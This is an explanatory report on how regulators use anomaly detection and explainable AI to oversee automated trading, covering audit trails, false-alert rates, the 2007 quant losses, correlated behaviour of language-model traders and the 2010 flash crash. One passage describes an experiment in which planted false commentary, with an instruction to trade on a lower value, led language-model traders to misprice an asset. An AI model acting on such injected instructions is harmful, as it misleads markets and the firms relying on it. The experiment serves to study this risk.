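# Explainable AI and anomaly detection for the oversight of automated systems in regulated markets

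## Automated systems in markets and how regulators watch them

Explainable AI is a set of methods for explaining why a computer model produced a particular output. Anomaly detection is the search for unusual records. Market regulators use both to oversee automated systems, meaning software that places orders, sets prices or submits bids without a person approving each one. On a stock exchange, such software sends and withdraws orders faster than a person could follow. In an electricity market, it may offer a power station's output for each hour of the next day, and in an online shop, it may cut the price of a toaster minutes after a rival does.

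The word "regulator" covers public authorities, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the exchanges and market monitors that act under an authority's rules. Regulators look for misconduct, such as a trader pushing a price up in order to sell at the top. They also look for systemic instability, a disturbance that spreads through many participants or markets and disrupts trading or funding. Instability can occur without misconduct, and each firm involved can look ordinary when examined alone.

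Many automated systems follow a few fixed instructions and use no machine learning. However, IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) that firms increasingly use AI in algorithmic trading and in their own surveillance and compliance work. A regulator may now use one machine learning model to monitor trading driven by another.

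### One order in an order book

*Limit Order Books*, a survey by Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book to bring buyers and sellers together. A limit order to buy is a commitment to buy up to a stated quantity at no more than a stated price. When it arrives, the exchange's matching software immediately trades it against a standing sell order that can meet it. If there is none, the new order joins the order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, arranged by price. The highest standing price to buy is the bid, the lowest standing price to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Orders with better prices trade first, and at equal prices most exchanges favour the earlier order.

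Gould and colleagues give a small example book with a bid of $1.50 and an ask of $1.53. Suppose an automated system sends an order to buy three lots at $1.51 (a lot is the smallest quantity the market trades). Nobody is selling that cheaply, so the order waits. It is now the bid, and the spread has narrowed from three cents to two. Several things can happen next:

- **Fill.** A seller arrives with four lots and will accept $1.50. Three go to the automated system at $1.51, because trades take place at the price of the standing order, and the fourth goes to the next buyer in line at $1.50. Orders can also fill in part. In an example from *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010), an order for 2,000 Microsoft shares finds sellers for 1,700 at an acceptable price, and the other 300 wait at the top of the buy side.
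- **Change.** The system gets impatient and raises its limit to $1.55. This amounts to cancelling the old order and sending a new one. It buys three lots immediately from the cheapest sellers, starting at $1.53, and the ask moves up to $1.54.
- **Cancel.** The system withdraws the order before anyone trades with it. The bid falls back to $1.50.

A buy order placed inside the spread shows other traders a higher bid and a narrower spread until it is cancelled, even if it never trades. A manipulator can exploit this by posting orders that were never meant to trade. But cancelling is also routine. *Continuous-time Modeling of Bid-Ask Spread and Price Dynamics in Limit Order Books* (2013) attributes high cancellation rates to "fleeting" orders, which traders place inside the spread and withdraw at once if nobody responds. *Survival Models for the Duration of Bid-Ask Spread Deviations* (2014) gives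 other innocent reasons, such as that an algorithm may be chasing a moving market price or probing for hidden buyers and sellers. A regulator that treated every burst of cancellations as suspect would therefore spend most of its time investigating honest traders.

### Who watches, and with what data

The firm that runs an automated system has the best view of it, because it holds the code, the settings, the positions and a log of every order. It can see its competitors' activity only through prices and public data feeds. Firms also have to monitor their own trading for manipulation, and they do this unevenly. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has repeatedly criticised firms for poorly tuned alerts, weak documentation and rarely reviewing activity across products or customers.

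An exchange sees all the orders its members send it. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) reports that exchange-run platforms such as Nasdaq's Smarts detect complex schemes with reasonable accuracy because they have full order-book data, which most outside researchers cannot get or afford. But an exchange cannot see trading elsewhere. In a letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) counted 29 US securities exchanges, roughly 40 alternative trading systems, and hundreds of brokers that fill customers' orders from their own inventory. Over 40% of US share volume trades off exchanges. FINRA concluded that no single market or self-regulator could supply a complete record. It has an interest in this conclusion because a FINRA subsidiary operates the shared record, but the number of venues supports it.

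That leaves the public authority, which can in principle see across venues. How much it really sees depends on which record it opens. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) goes through the main ones:

| Record | Contains | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic "blue sheets", which brokers supply on request | Executed trades, with customers' names and addresses | Orders, routing, changes and cancellations |
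| Clearing-house reports | Daily trade counts, volumes and options positions | Individual orders |
| Market data feeds | Quotes and trades from the venues | Any way to follow one order from start to finish |
| Consolidated audit trail | Each order's origin, routing, changes, cancellations and executions, across venues | Customers' names |

An audit trail is a set of time-stamped records of orders, changes, cancellations and trades, linked to whoever made them. An investigator with only the blue sheets would not see the cancelled $1.51 order, because blue sheets record only completed trades.

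The consolidated audit trail grew out of the crash of May 6, 2010, when the SEC found it could not accurately rebuild that day's order books. FINRA's earlier audit trail received no data directly from the exchanges and did not cover options. The SEC ordered a replacement in 2012, and the exchanges and FINRA declared it complete in July 2024. Each event in an order's life has an identifier, which the system uses to link the events into one history. A coded customer number lets a regulator follow one customer across several brokers. Since an amendment in January 2026, however, the regulator's staff have had to get the customer's name separately, through the blue sheets or a manual request.

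The 2016 plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year. In 2024 the system took in 154 trillion, or some 610 billion per trading day. Its costs also grew, and on November 20, 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the system, with funding from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that existing reporting continues in the meantime. The CAT covers US shares and listed options, but not currencies or electricity.

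### Three ways to find an anomaly

Free Writings' *FINRA Advances Regulatory Mission Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual arrangement at FINRA, where algorithms scan hundreds of billions of market events a day and staff may then investigate what they find. Most such detectors give each record, account or trading day an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from what the detector treats as normal. A score that crosses a threshold triggers an alert, which goes to a person. Detectors differ mainly in how they determine what is normal.

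A fixed rule flags activity that crosses a threshold set by a person, such as any account that cancels more than 95% of its orders within a second. Rules take little computing power to run, and the analyst who gets an alert knows exactly why it fired. But a trader who guesses the threshold can stay just under it, and people only write rules for schemes they have thought of.

Models trained on known cases learn from past examples that people have marked as manipulative or honest, then look for similar behavior. Chen and Hybinette (2026) note in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* that confirmed cases from regulators are so scarce that many researchers invent examples of manipulation and insert them into the data. Cryptocurrency "pump-and-dump" schemes are an exception, because the promoters announce them on their own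 social media channels.

Some models learn what normal trading looks like, so they need few or no confirmed cases of manipulation. An autoencoder, one common type, is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training on ordinary trading, it rebuilds familiar patterns well and strange ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. Another type, the isolation forest, scores a record by how few random splits of the data it takes to separate it from the rest. Chen and Hybinette point out that such models usually learn what is statistically rare, which is not the same as what is manipulative. An election result or the expiry of a batch of options contracts, for example, is rare but not manipulative. If the training data contain manipulation that nobody noticed, the model may also learn it as normal.

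Regulators have moved towards machine-learning models. FINRA had shifted most of its manipulation surveillance to deep learning (neural networks with many layers) by the time it released *Deep Learning* (2022), a podcast on the project.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose traders send 10 million orders in a day, and 100 of them are manipulative. A detector catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That sounds like a very good detector. It raises:

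- 0.90 × 100 = 90 alerts on manipulative orders
- 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 alerts on honest ones

So the analysts receive about 10,090 alerts a day, and 0.9% of them are real. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing one day's alerts would take around 210 eight-hour days of analyst time.

Two measures describe this result. Recall is the share of real cases that raise an alert, here 90%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real cases, here 0.9%. In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are manipulative, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of honest orders that the detector flags by mistake,

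precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *p* at one in 100,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so better recall hardly improves precision. A detector that caught all 100 manipulative orders would still have a precision of only 1%. Flagging fewer honest orders would help more, but for half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag only about one honest order in 111,000, compared with one in 1,000 now.

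Chen and Hybinette tested seven anomaly detectors on Indian index options data from 209 trading days in 2024. The Indian regulator had identified manipulation on ten of those days. Their plain autoencoder flagged 41 days and caught all ten, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 24.4%. An isolation forest raised fewer alerts (31) but missed two of the ten.

The autoencoder had a precision of 24.4%, compared with 0.9% for the hypothetical detector above, even though it produced false alarms at a much higher rate. It flagged 31 of the 199 days that were not real cases, or about 16%, compared with 0.1% for the hypothetical detector. Its precision was higher because it classified whole days, nearly 5% of which were real cases. Anyone comparing two surveillance systems by precision needs to know what each one counts (orders, accounts or days) and how common misconduct is among them.

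The 24.4% precision is also a lower bound. The regulator listed the days it had identified but never certified the others as clean, so some of the 31 "false" alerts may be manipulation that nobody has confirmed. The problem is worse for recall, because the ten out of ten covers only known days, and a regulator would need to count the cases it missed to calculate recall properly.

Some alerts result from reporting problems rather than from how anyone traded. When brokers began reporting trades in foreign government bonds to FINRA in late 2023, FINRA checked the reports for accuracy and timeliness. Alerts fell by 78% within a few months once FINRA contacted the firms and they corrected their reporting, according to FINRA's *Expanding Rapid Remediation*. In a separate case, a firm misreported about 30 million events to the consolidated audit trail. A detector trained on such records partly learns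 to recognize clerical errors.

### What counts as an explanation

Because so many alerts are false, an analyst needs a reason to open one case before another. Machine-learning detectors often give only a score. Explanation is the proposed remedy, but people use the word to mean several things.

Transparency is the extent to which an outsider can obtain the data, code, records and reasons behind a system's actions. It is separate from how easy the system is to understand. A regulator given every parameter of a large neural network still wouldn't know why the network made a particular sale, and a firm may keep a three-line trading rule secret even if anyone could easily follow it.

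An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can follow, such as a short rule or a small decision tree (a branching series of if-then tests). *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites research suggesting that people can keep track of only about seven rules or branches. By that standard, a tree with 500 branches is too large to be interpretable.

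A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a model's output after the model has produced it. One kind, an attribution, divides the output among the inputs. The best-known attribution method, SHAP, does this with Shapley values, which average what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could be added. LIME makes slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simpler model to the original model's outputs for those copies. Another kind, a counterfactual, gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. For example, an alert would not have fired if the account had cancelled 60 orders in that minute instead of 400.

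Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model works inside and "explainability" for why it gave a particular output. The US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round, so it helps to check which convention an official document follows. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also treat transparency as a precondition, since a regulator without a full view of a system may be unable to assess anyone's explanation of it.

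They list serious weaknesses in post hoc methods. An explanation may not match what the model did, and a small change in the input can produce a completely different explanation. There is no accepted test of whether an explanation is correct, and a wrong one can look plausible. Their paper is mostly about banks' risk and lending models, but none of these weaknesses is specific to lending.

### The firm's system and the regulator's alert

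There are two separate things a regulator might want explained, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

An analyst who receives an alert from a regulator's anomaly detector wants to know why it picked out this account or this day. Chen and Hybinette argue that a regulator cannot act on an alert that merely marks a day as unusual, so they attach an attribution to every alert. It divides the detector's reconstruction error among three inputs, which are the option's price, its implied volatility (the market's estimate of future price swings) and a measure of how fast the option's sensitivity to the index was changing. The attribution shows how much each input contributed to the error, not the probability that anyone broke the law. Chen and Hybinette call the output "a review priority, not a verdict", which seems right. The two highest-scoring alerts outside the regulator's list fell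 on June 4 and 5, 2024, as India's general election results came in, and the attributions could not settle whether they reflected volatile but honest trading or misconduct.

The other is the firm's trading system. The regulator's detector can't show why that system sent its orders, because the detector works from the traces the orders left in the market. The reason has to be found in the firm's code, settings, test results and logs, and in what its staff remember. If an attribution puts most of an alert down to a high cancellation rate, the analyst learns what set off the detector, but not why the trading system was cancelling orders. It may have been cancelling because the price kept moving or because its owner wanted to mislead other traders, and the attribution would look the same in both cases.

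The source of an explanation also matters. A regulator can test an explanation of its own detector against the detector itself, but an explanation of a trading system usually comes from the firm, which may be under investigation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research in which people manipulated opaque models to produce misleading explanations, and the argument that post hoc methods work badly between adversaries. Even an honest firm may not fully understand the system it uses. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited in the same paper, half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. Regulators can test how a system behaves as well as asking for reasons. When the Swiss regulator FINMA looks closely at an application, it examines what drives the results and how the application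 behaves under different conditions.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions help compare a stock-market crash, a power auction and two online shops raising prices in step, though these cases have little in common on the surface.

1. **What data did the watcher have?** Orders or only trades, one venue or all of them, with or without the identity of the trader. This sets a limit on what any detector could have found, however clever.
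2. **What counted as normal?** It might be last year's trading, a written limit, the cost of running a power station or the price that competition would have produced. Each choice makes some kinds of misconduct visible and hides others.
3. **What explanation did anyone produce, and for whom?** An analyst sorting alerts, a judge and a firm's own risk manager need different things, and an explanation of an alert is no use to someone who asked about the trading system.
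4. **How long did it take?** Delay begins with the data. Exchanges and FINRA used to supply provisional links between the events in an order's life by 9 p.m. on the day after the trade. Under an SEC order described in Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), the routine deadline is now 8 a.m. on the fifth day, and regulators have to ask if they want anything sooner. There is a limit at the other end too. Amendments that the SEC approved in March 2026 allow the audit trail's operator to delete data more than three years old, as Mondaq's *The CAT’s New Diet* reports, so an inquiry that starts late enough may find the orders gone.

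## Similar trading strategies and the losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, a group of hedge funds that used computers to choose shares lost far more than their risk models had allowed for. Most were "market-neutral", meaning that they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others. To sell short, a fund borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later. The fund's gains and losses from a rise or fall in the whole market should then roughly cancel out.

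On Tuesday the 7th and Wednesday the 8th, the funds lost heavily while the main share indexes rose. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell only on Thursday, by 2.95%. On Friday, most of the price moves that had hurt the funds reversed. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, cite press reports of month-to-date losses between 5% and 30% at some of the most consistently profitable funds. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, nobody would expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe, so the funds had badly misjudged their own risk.

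Nobody had to break a rule for this to happen, and no fund's software had to malfunction.

### How one fund's sale becomes another's loss

Khandani and Lo call their explanation the "unwind hypothesis". It goes like this:

1. A large fund or a bank's trading desk needs cash, or wants to take less risk. Khandani and Lo suspect losses on subprime mortgages, which many firms would have confronted in early August as they finished valuing their July holdings. The firm sells what it can sell fastest, which is its shares.
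2. The shares it owned fall as it sells them. The shares it had sold short rise as it buys them back.
3. Other funds with the same positions lose on both sides, though they have not traded at all. The market as a whole hardly moves, because the purchases balance the sales.
4. These funds have borrowed heavily. Their own capital shrinks, their debts do not, and they reach limits set by their lenders or their own risk managers. They start selling the same shares.
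5. Prices keep moving the same way until the sellers finish, or until someone with spare cash notices the bargains.

Step 3 depends on the funds resembling each other. They did so partly because their managers tested ideas on the same historical data and found the same patterns, for example that shares that are cheap relative to profits tend to do well. Many also used the same commercial risk software. By the start of 2007, funds in the two relevant categories of one hedge-fund database held over $160 billion. Traders call a strategy "crowded" when too much money is invested in it for the profit available.

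Crowding also led funds to borrow more. Khandani and Lo tracked a simple trading rule whose average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. A fund that held total positions worth twice its capital in 1998 would have needed positions worth almost nine times its capital to earn as much in 2007. A fund could not easily borrow less than its competitors, because it would report lower returns and might lose its investors.

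### Rebuilding the week from public prices

Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's positions, so they simulated a strategy of the kind such funds might run. Each day, it buys the previous day's losers and sells short the previous day's winners. With *N* stocks, the amount held in stock *i* is

*w*ᵢ = −(1/*N*)(*r*ᵢ − *r*ₘ)

where *r*ᵢ is the stock's return on the previous day and *r*ₘ is the average return across all the stocks. If the average stock rose 1%, the rule shorts a stock that rose 3% and buys an equal amount of one that fell 1%. The purchases and short sales always balance.

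This "contrarian" rule makes money when prices overshoot and come back. It loses when the same stocks keep falling (or rising) day after day, a pattern that a large, sustained liquidation produces. Its daily return is therefore a crude anomaly score for hidden selling that anyone can calculate from public share prices.

| Date in August 2007 | Return with 2:1 leverage | Return with 8:1 leverage |
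|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Leverage here means purchases plus short sales, divided by capital. Ordinary US margin rules allowed at most 2:1 for such a portfolio, and Khandani and Lo treat that level as unleveraged. Broker-dealers, which those rules did not cover, could borrow more. At 8:1, each dollar of capital supports $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales. The strategy's daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of 0.52%, so Khandani and Lo calculate that the unleveraged three-day loss of 6.85% was a 7.6-standard-deviation event.

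At 8:1 leverage, a fund with $100 on Tuesday morning had about $75 by Thursday's close. If it kept its positions, it recovered to about $93 on Friday. A fund that halved its positions on Thursday night finished with about $84, so cutting risk just before the rebound more than doubled its loss. For the whole week, including Monday, the unleveraged strategy lost just 0.43%, so a regulator checking weekly returns would have seen nothing unusual.

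The evidence for a forced or hurried sale is fairly good. The losses began without any market news to explain them. The quick rebound fits a seller who needed cash, since prices would have stayed down if the seller had known something bad about the companies. The losses were also worst among mid-sized companies, with a three-day fall of 9.33% in the fourth of ten size groups. Funds of this type probably concentrated there, because the smallest shares are hard to trade in bulk and the largest offered little profit. The same trading rule had no unusual losses in August and September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing after losses on bonds.

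But the simulation can't identify the first seller, or show that anyone forced it to sell. Khandani and Lo concede that several managers may have chosen to reduce risk at the same time, without realising how many others held the same shares. The 8:1 figure is also inferred from the borrowing a fund would have needed to match its 1998 returns, not from any fund's accounts. The rule uses only the previous day's prices, ignores trading costs, and is a poor stand-in for funds that chose shares by studying company accounts.

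Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual transactions to re-examine the episode in a second paper also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* Their simulations pointed to a short unwind on Wednesday, August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday, August 6, from the opening until 1 p.m., both before the first bad day in the table. The simulations also suggested that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew some of their capital starting on August 8, leaving fewer buyers for what the funds were selling. Using portfolios built on five common ways of valuing shares, Khandani and Lo found signs that the unwinding had begun in July and continued until the end of the year, though the funds remained anonymous.

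### Three funds that each pass their own checks

Suppose funds A, B and C each have $100 million of capital and $300 million of loans, and each invests the full $400 million in the same basket of shares. The example omits short positions, which would have the same effect in reverse. Every $100 million of selling lowers the basket's price by 1%.

Each fund's risk manager asks what would happen if that fund alone had to sell everything. The price would fall by 4%, and the fund would lose at most $16 million, which is within its $20 million limit. If all three funds sold, however, $1.2 billion of shares would reach the market and the price would fall by 12%. Each fund could then lose up to $48 million, almost half its capital.

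One fund's decision to sell can force the others to sell too. Suppose only A chooses to sell. The price drops 4%, and B and C are each left with $84 million of capital and $384 million of shares. If their lenders allow $4 of shares for each $1 of capital, each may keep only $336 million of shares and must sell $48 million. Their combined sales push the price down by about another 1%, which forces further, smaller sales, and the process soon dies out. With twelve funds in B's position instead of two, the first round of forced sales would come to $576 million. The price would fall by 5.8%, more than the 4% caused by A's sale, and the next round of forced sales would be even larger.

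So B's safety depends on how many other funds hold the basket, which B's records do not show. A regulator could have B's code, its settings and a perfect explanation of every trade it had ever made, and still not know whether B was in the mild or the disastrous version of this example. Transparency has this limit when firms and regulators apply it to one system at a time, as they usually do.

Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys companies whose identification codes are odd and shorts those whose codes are even. Anyone can understand the rule, and it has no economic content. Yet if one large follower liquidates, all the others lose money. The losses come from holding the same positions, which two funds can reach through models that have nothing else in common.

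A regulator would therefore need each fund's positions, its borrowing, and the terms on which its lenders can demand more collateral. It could then measure how much the funds' portfolios overlap. One simple measure for two funds adds up the smaller of their two portfolio weights in each stock, which gives 0% for funds with nothing in common and 100% for identical ones. The regulator would also need to consider the funds' sizes, because sharing 30% of a portfolio with a giant fund can be more dangerous than sharing 90% with a tiny one. It could also run a joint stress test, which applies one shock to every fund at once, lets the forced sales move prices, and repeats until the selling stops, as in the example above but with real holdings.

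Nobody could map the links between hedge funds in 2007. Khandani and Lo wrote that there was virtually no data for doing so, and that no US regulator had a mandate to monitor the systemic risk the funds posed. They favoured a body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, to study financial blow-ups. The consolidated audit trail now gives US regulators a record of orders across venues, which could show selling like that of August 2007 as it happened. It does not record loans or total holdings, so it could not show which fund would have to sell next.

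### Whether AI makes firms more alike

The quantitative funds of 2007 wrote their own models, but a firm that now builds a trading system on a large language model usually starts from one that a few companies supply to everyone. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) mathematically analyze many AI agents built on one such model. They conclude that the model is a common exposure, which adding more agents does not dilute. Their parameters are illustrative, so the result shows how the danger would arise but not how large it would be.

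Regulators can't yet measure whether AI is making market participants move together. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on a survey of the authorities whose work the board coordinates internationally, which received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few of the respondents collected any data on this. Fewer than half gathered data on AI adoption every year, and none did so more often.

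The board concluded that direct indicators, such as stress-test results or a measure of how AI models interact, were not available. It suggested three proxies:

- **Shared models.** How many institutions use each of the popular pre-trained models, or the same training data.
- **Statistical association.** Whether prices become more volatile, or move together more, in markets where firms adopt AI. As an early example, the board cites a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, price variability and spreads.
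- **Autonomy.** How far AI systems in important markets act without a person.

All three are worth having, but none would have revealed the crowding of 2007. Counting users of a model does not show what they bought or how much they borrowed, and a statistical association may appear only after the damage is done. The board also noted that there was still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, whose results seem to conflict.

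#### Models that do not follow the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) studied herding, which they define as ignoring one's private information to follow the market. They gave four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon the instructions from an earlier experiment, in which 32 finance professionals traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see what others had done and got a private signal that was right 70% of the time.

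In one version, following the signal was always the best choice. The professionals followed it 46% of the time and the models 61%. In the other version, the price adjusted too slowly to earlier trades, so joining the crowd was sometimes profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026) report that the professionals herded in about 6% of their decisions and the models never did.

The models avoided herding partly by making a mistake. In one round, the price was 62, and four of the six earlier decisions had been purchases and one a sale. The model estimated the asset's value from its own signal alone, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. Taking the earlier trades into account gives 96 or 83, both above the price, so buying was the profitable choice either way. When Hansen and Lee coached the models towards optimal decisions, the models' average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A trading firm would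 therefore want the coached models, but these herded 47% of the time.

Three of the four models followed their signals in every decision of the second version, so they would have made identical trades whenever they received identical signals. This uniformity did no harm in the experiment because each trader received its own signal, but real firms often read the same news. Hansen and Lee stated explicitly that the use of similar models across firms was a separate problem, which they had not studied.

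#### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how similarly seven language models responded to 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its fair value, along with recent trends and analysts' opinions. Some agreement is desirable, since every model ought to buy a share worth $120 that is selling for $100. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's response that the price gap explained and measured how strongly the remainders were correlated across models.

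If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across *N* models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. In the experiment, one model's variance was 0.021, and adding models could not reduce it below 0.010, so any number of these models gave no more diversification than about two independent ones would. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a survey, cites a similar result from a prediction market, in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

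The more capable two models were, the more their remainders agreed, and sharing a supplier made no significant difference. This weakens the case for solving the problem by spreading business among suppliers. The evidence is somewhat limited, though, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are far from independent observations.

Ross and colleagues then put language-model traders into a simulated market. When the models saw a roughly accurate fair-value signal, their agreement helped, and the price stayed closer to fair value as they replaced random traders. Next, the researchers gave every model eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error grew to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Orders from one model,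 Claude Sonnet 4.6, moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, down from 100% with neutral commentary.

The false commentary was an extreme test because it included an instruction to trade on the lower value, and real news reports rarely all agree. The test still explains most of the apparent conflict with Hansen and Lee. Traders that rely on their own information steady a market if that information is independent, but if they all rely on the same wrong information, they can push the price away from fair value without copying each other.

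#### Do different models, data and people limit the risk?

Markets contain many models, which use different data and are supervised by people, so there is serious reason to doubt the more pessimistic results. *Machine Spirits* (2026) gives this doubt some support, since it found that different language models behaved in widely different ways in a laboratory market with six traders and 50 periods. Ross and colleagues never tested a mixture of model families in their simulated market, where each run combined a single family with random traders. However, *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used less varied strategies than human participants in the same kind of experiment. Replacing people with models could therefore reduce the variety of strategies even if the models differ somewhat from one another.

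Traders using different models can also share a constraint. In the simulations by Ross and colleagues, traders started with the same portfolios and ran into their cash or inventory limits at about the same time, whichever model they used. Similarly, in August 2007, funds with separately written models hit similar borrowing limits in the same week.

Standard safety measures could make trading strategies more similar. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model traders showed human-like biases, which prompts could correct, and suggested that regulators might impose "cognitive guardrails" through prompts. But the survey of trading agents cites a stress test in which shared prompts concentrated the agents' trades. Guardrails could have the same effect if every firm copied them word for word.

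The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that institutions still seemed to make limited use of generative AI in critical functions. It added that more autonomous models may raise the risk of correlated trading because people would intervene less. A person can stop a system that is acting on obviously false news, but in August 2007 people were in charge throughout, and many made matters worse by cutting their positions on Wednesday and Thursday. Khandani and Lo call these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Each manager could see their own fund's losses and its lenders' demands, but not that other managers were cutting their positions too. Human oversight would help more if the overseers could see how crowded their positions were.

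Nagaraj and Lee want regulators to limit dependence on any single model before problems arise. Ross and colleagues doubt that a wider choice of suppliers is enough, and propose that regulators audit whole populations of models for correlated behaviour. A regulator could test every model that firms use for trading on the same few hundred scenarios and check which models err on the same ones. The regulator would not need to see any firm's positions, but the test would not show how much borrowed money each model controls.

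## Reconstructing the flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main share indexes fell by 5–6% within minutes, on top of earlier losses, and recovered almost as quickly. Traders call this the flash crash. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large US companies, was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed 348 points down. The losses of August 2007, by contrast, built up over several days and hardly showed in the main indexes.

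The crash started in a futures contract called the E-mini S&P 500. A buyer gains $50 for each point the S&P 500 rises and loses $50 for each point it falls, so one contract was equivalent to about $55,000 of shares that day. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis as a hedge, because the seller gains when the index falls. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and its regulator is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), not the SEC.

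### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

CFTC and SEC staff published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The table follows its executive summary, which MarketWatch reprinted in edited form as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Times are New York time. High-frequency traders are firms whose software trades very often and rarely holds a position for long.

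| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 | Worries about Greek government debt have pushed the Dow down about 2.5%. Standing orders to buy E-minis have shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion since early morning. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders are among the buyers and build up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
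| 2:41–2:44 | They sell about 2,000 contracts. The E-mini falls about 3% in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price drops another 1.7%, to its low of 1,056. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software halts trading for five seconds. |
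| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and begins to rise. |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares go on falling, some to a penny. |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling, into a rising market. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to where it was before the drop. |

The fund company's program followed one rule, which was to sell 9% of the total number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 4,500 in the next. If high-frequency traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it would aim to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had arrived who wanted to keep them. The program used high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling, but volume was an unreliable sign of that on May 6.

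The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought the cheap E-minis and sold individual shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share. SPY fell over 6% in four and a half minutes.

The five-second halt came from a CME safeguard against cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a stated level. If triggering the waiting stop orders would push the E-mini more than six index points, the software suspends trading. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt, and the exchange then reopens with an auction, as it does every morning. Buyers returned during those five seconds, though the price might have turned without the halt.

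In the share markets, many firms' trading software stopped automatically when prices moved past preset limits. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. A significant number withdrew completely. As with the crowded positions of 2007, reasonable caution by individual firms did severe damage when many acted at once.

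Some market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) met their duty to keep quoting both a buying and a selling price with "stub quotes", prices at which they never expected to trade, such as an offer to buy at one cent. When the other orders ran out, customers' orders traded against the stubs, at prices as low as a penny and as high as $100,000. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. The exchanges and FINRA cancelled these trades after the close, but trades below the 60% threshold stood, so a customer who had sold at 59% below the earlier price had to accept the loss.

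### Why the account took almost five months

The agencies released preliminary findings 12 days after the crash, according to SEC (2010), and the full report on September 30. The preliminary version was 151 pages long and used price, time and volume data for over 19 billion shares, plus millisecond-by-millisecond records of the best quotes on each exchange for over 7,800 securities. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) nonetheless called it "not very illuminating".

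The futures trading was comparatively easy to reconstruct because it had all happened on one exchange. CME gave the CFTC a record of each trade showing the accounts on both sides, the time to the nearest second, the trade's place in the sequence, and which side had accepted a standing order.

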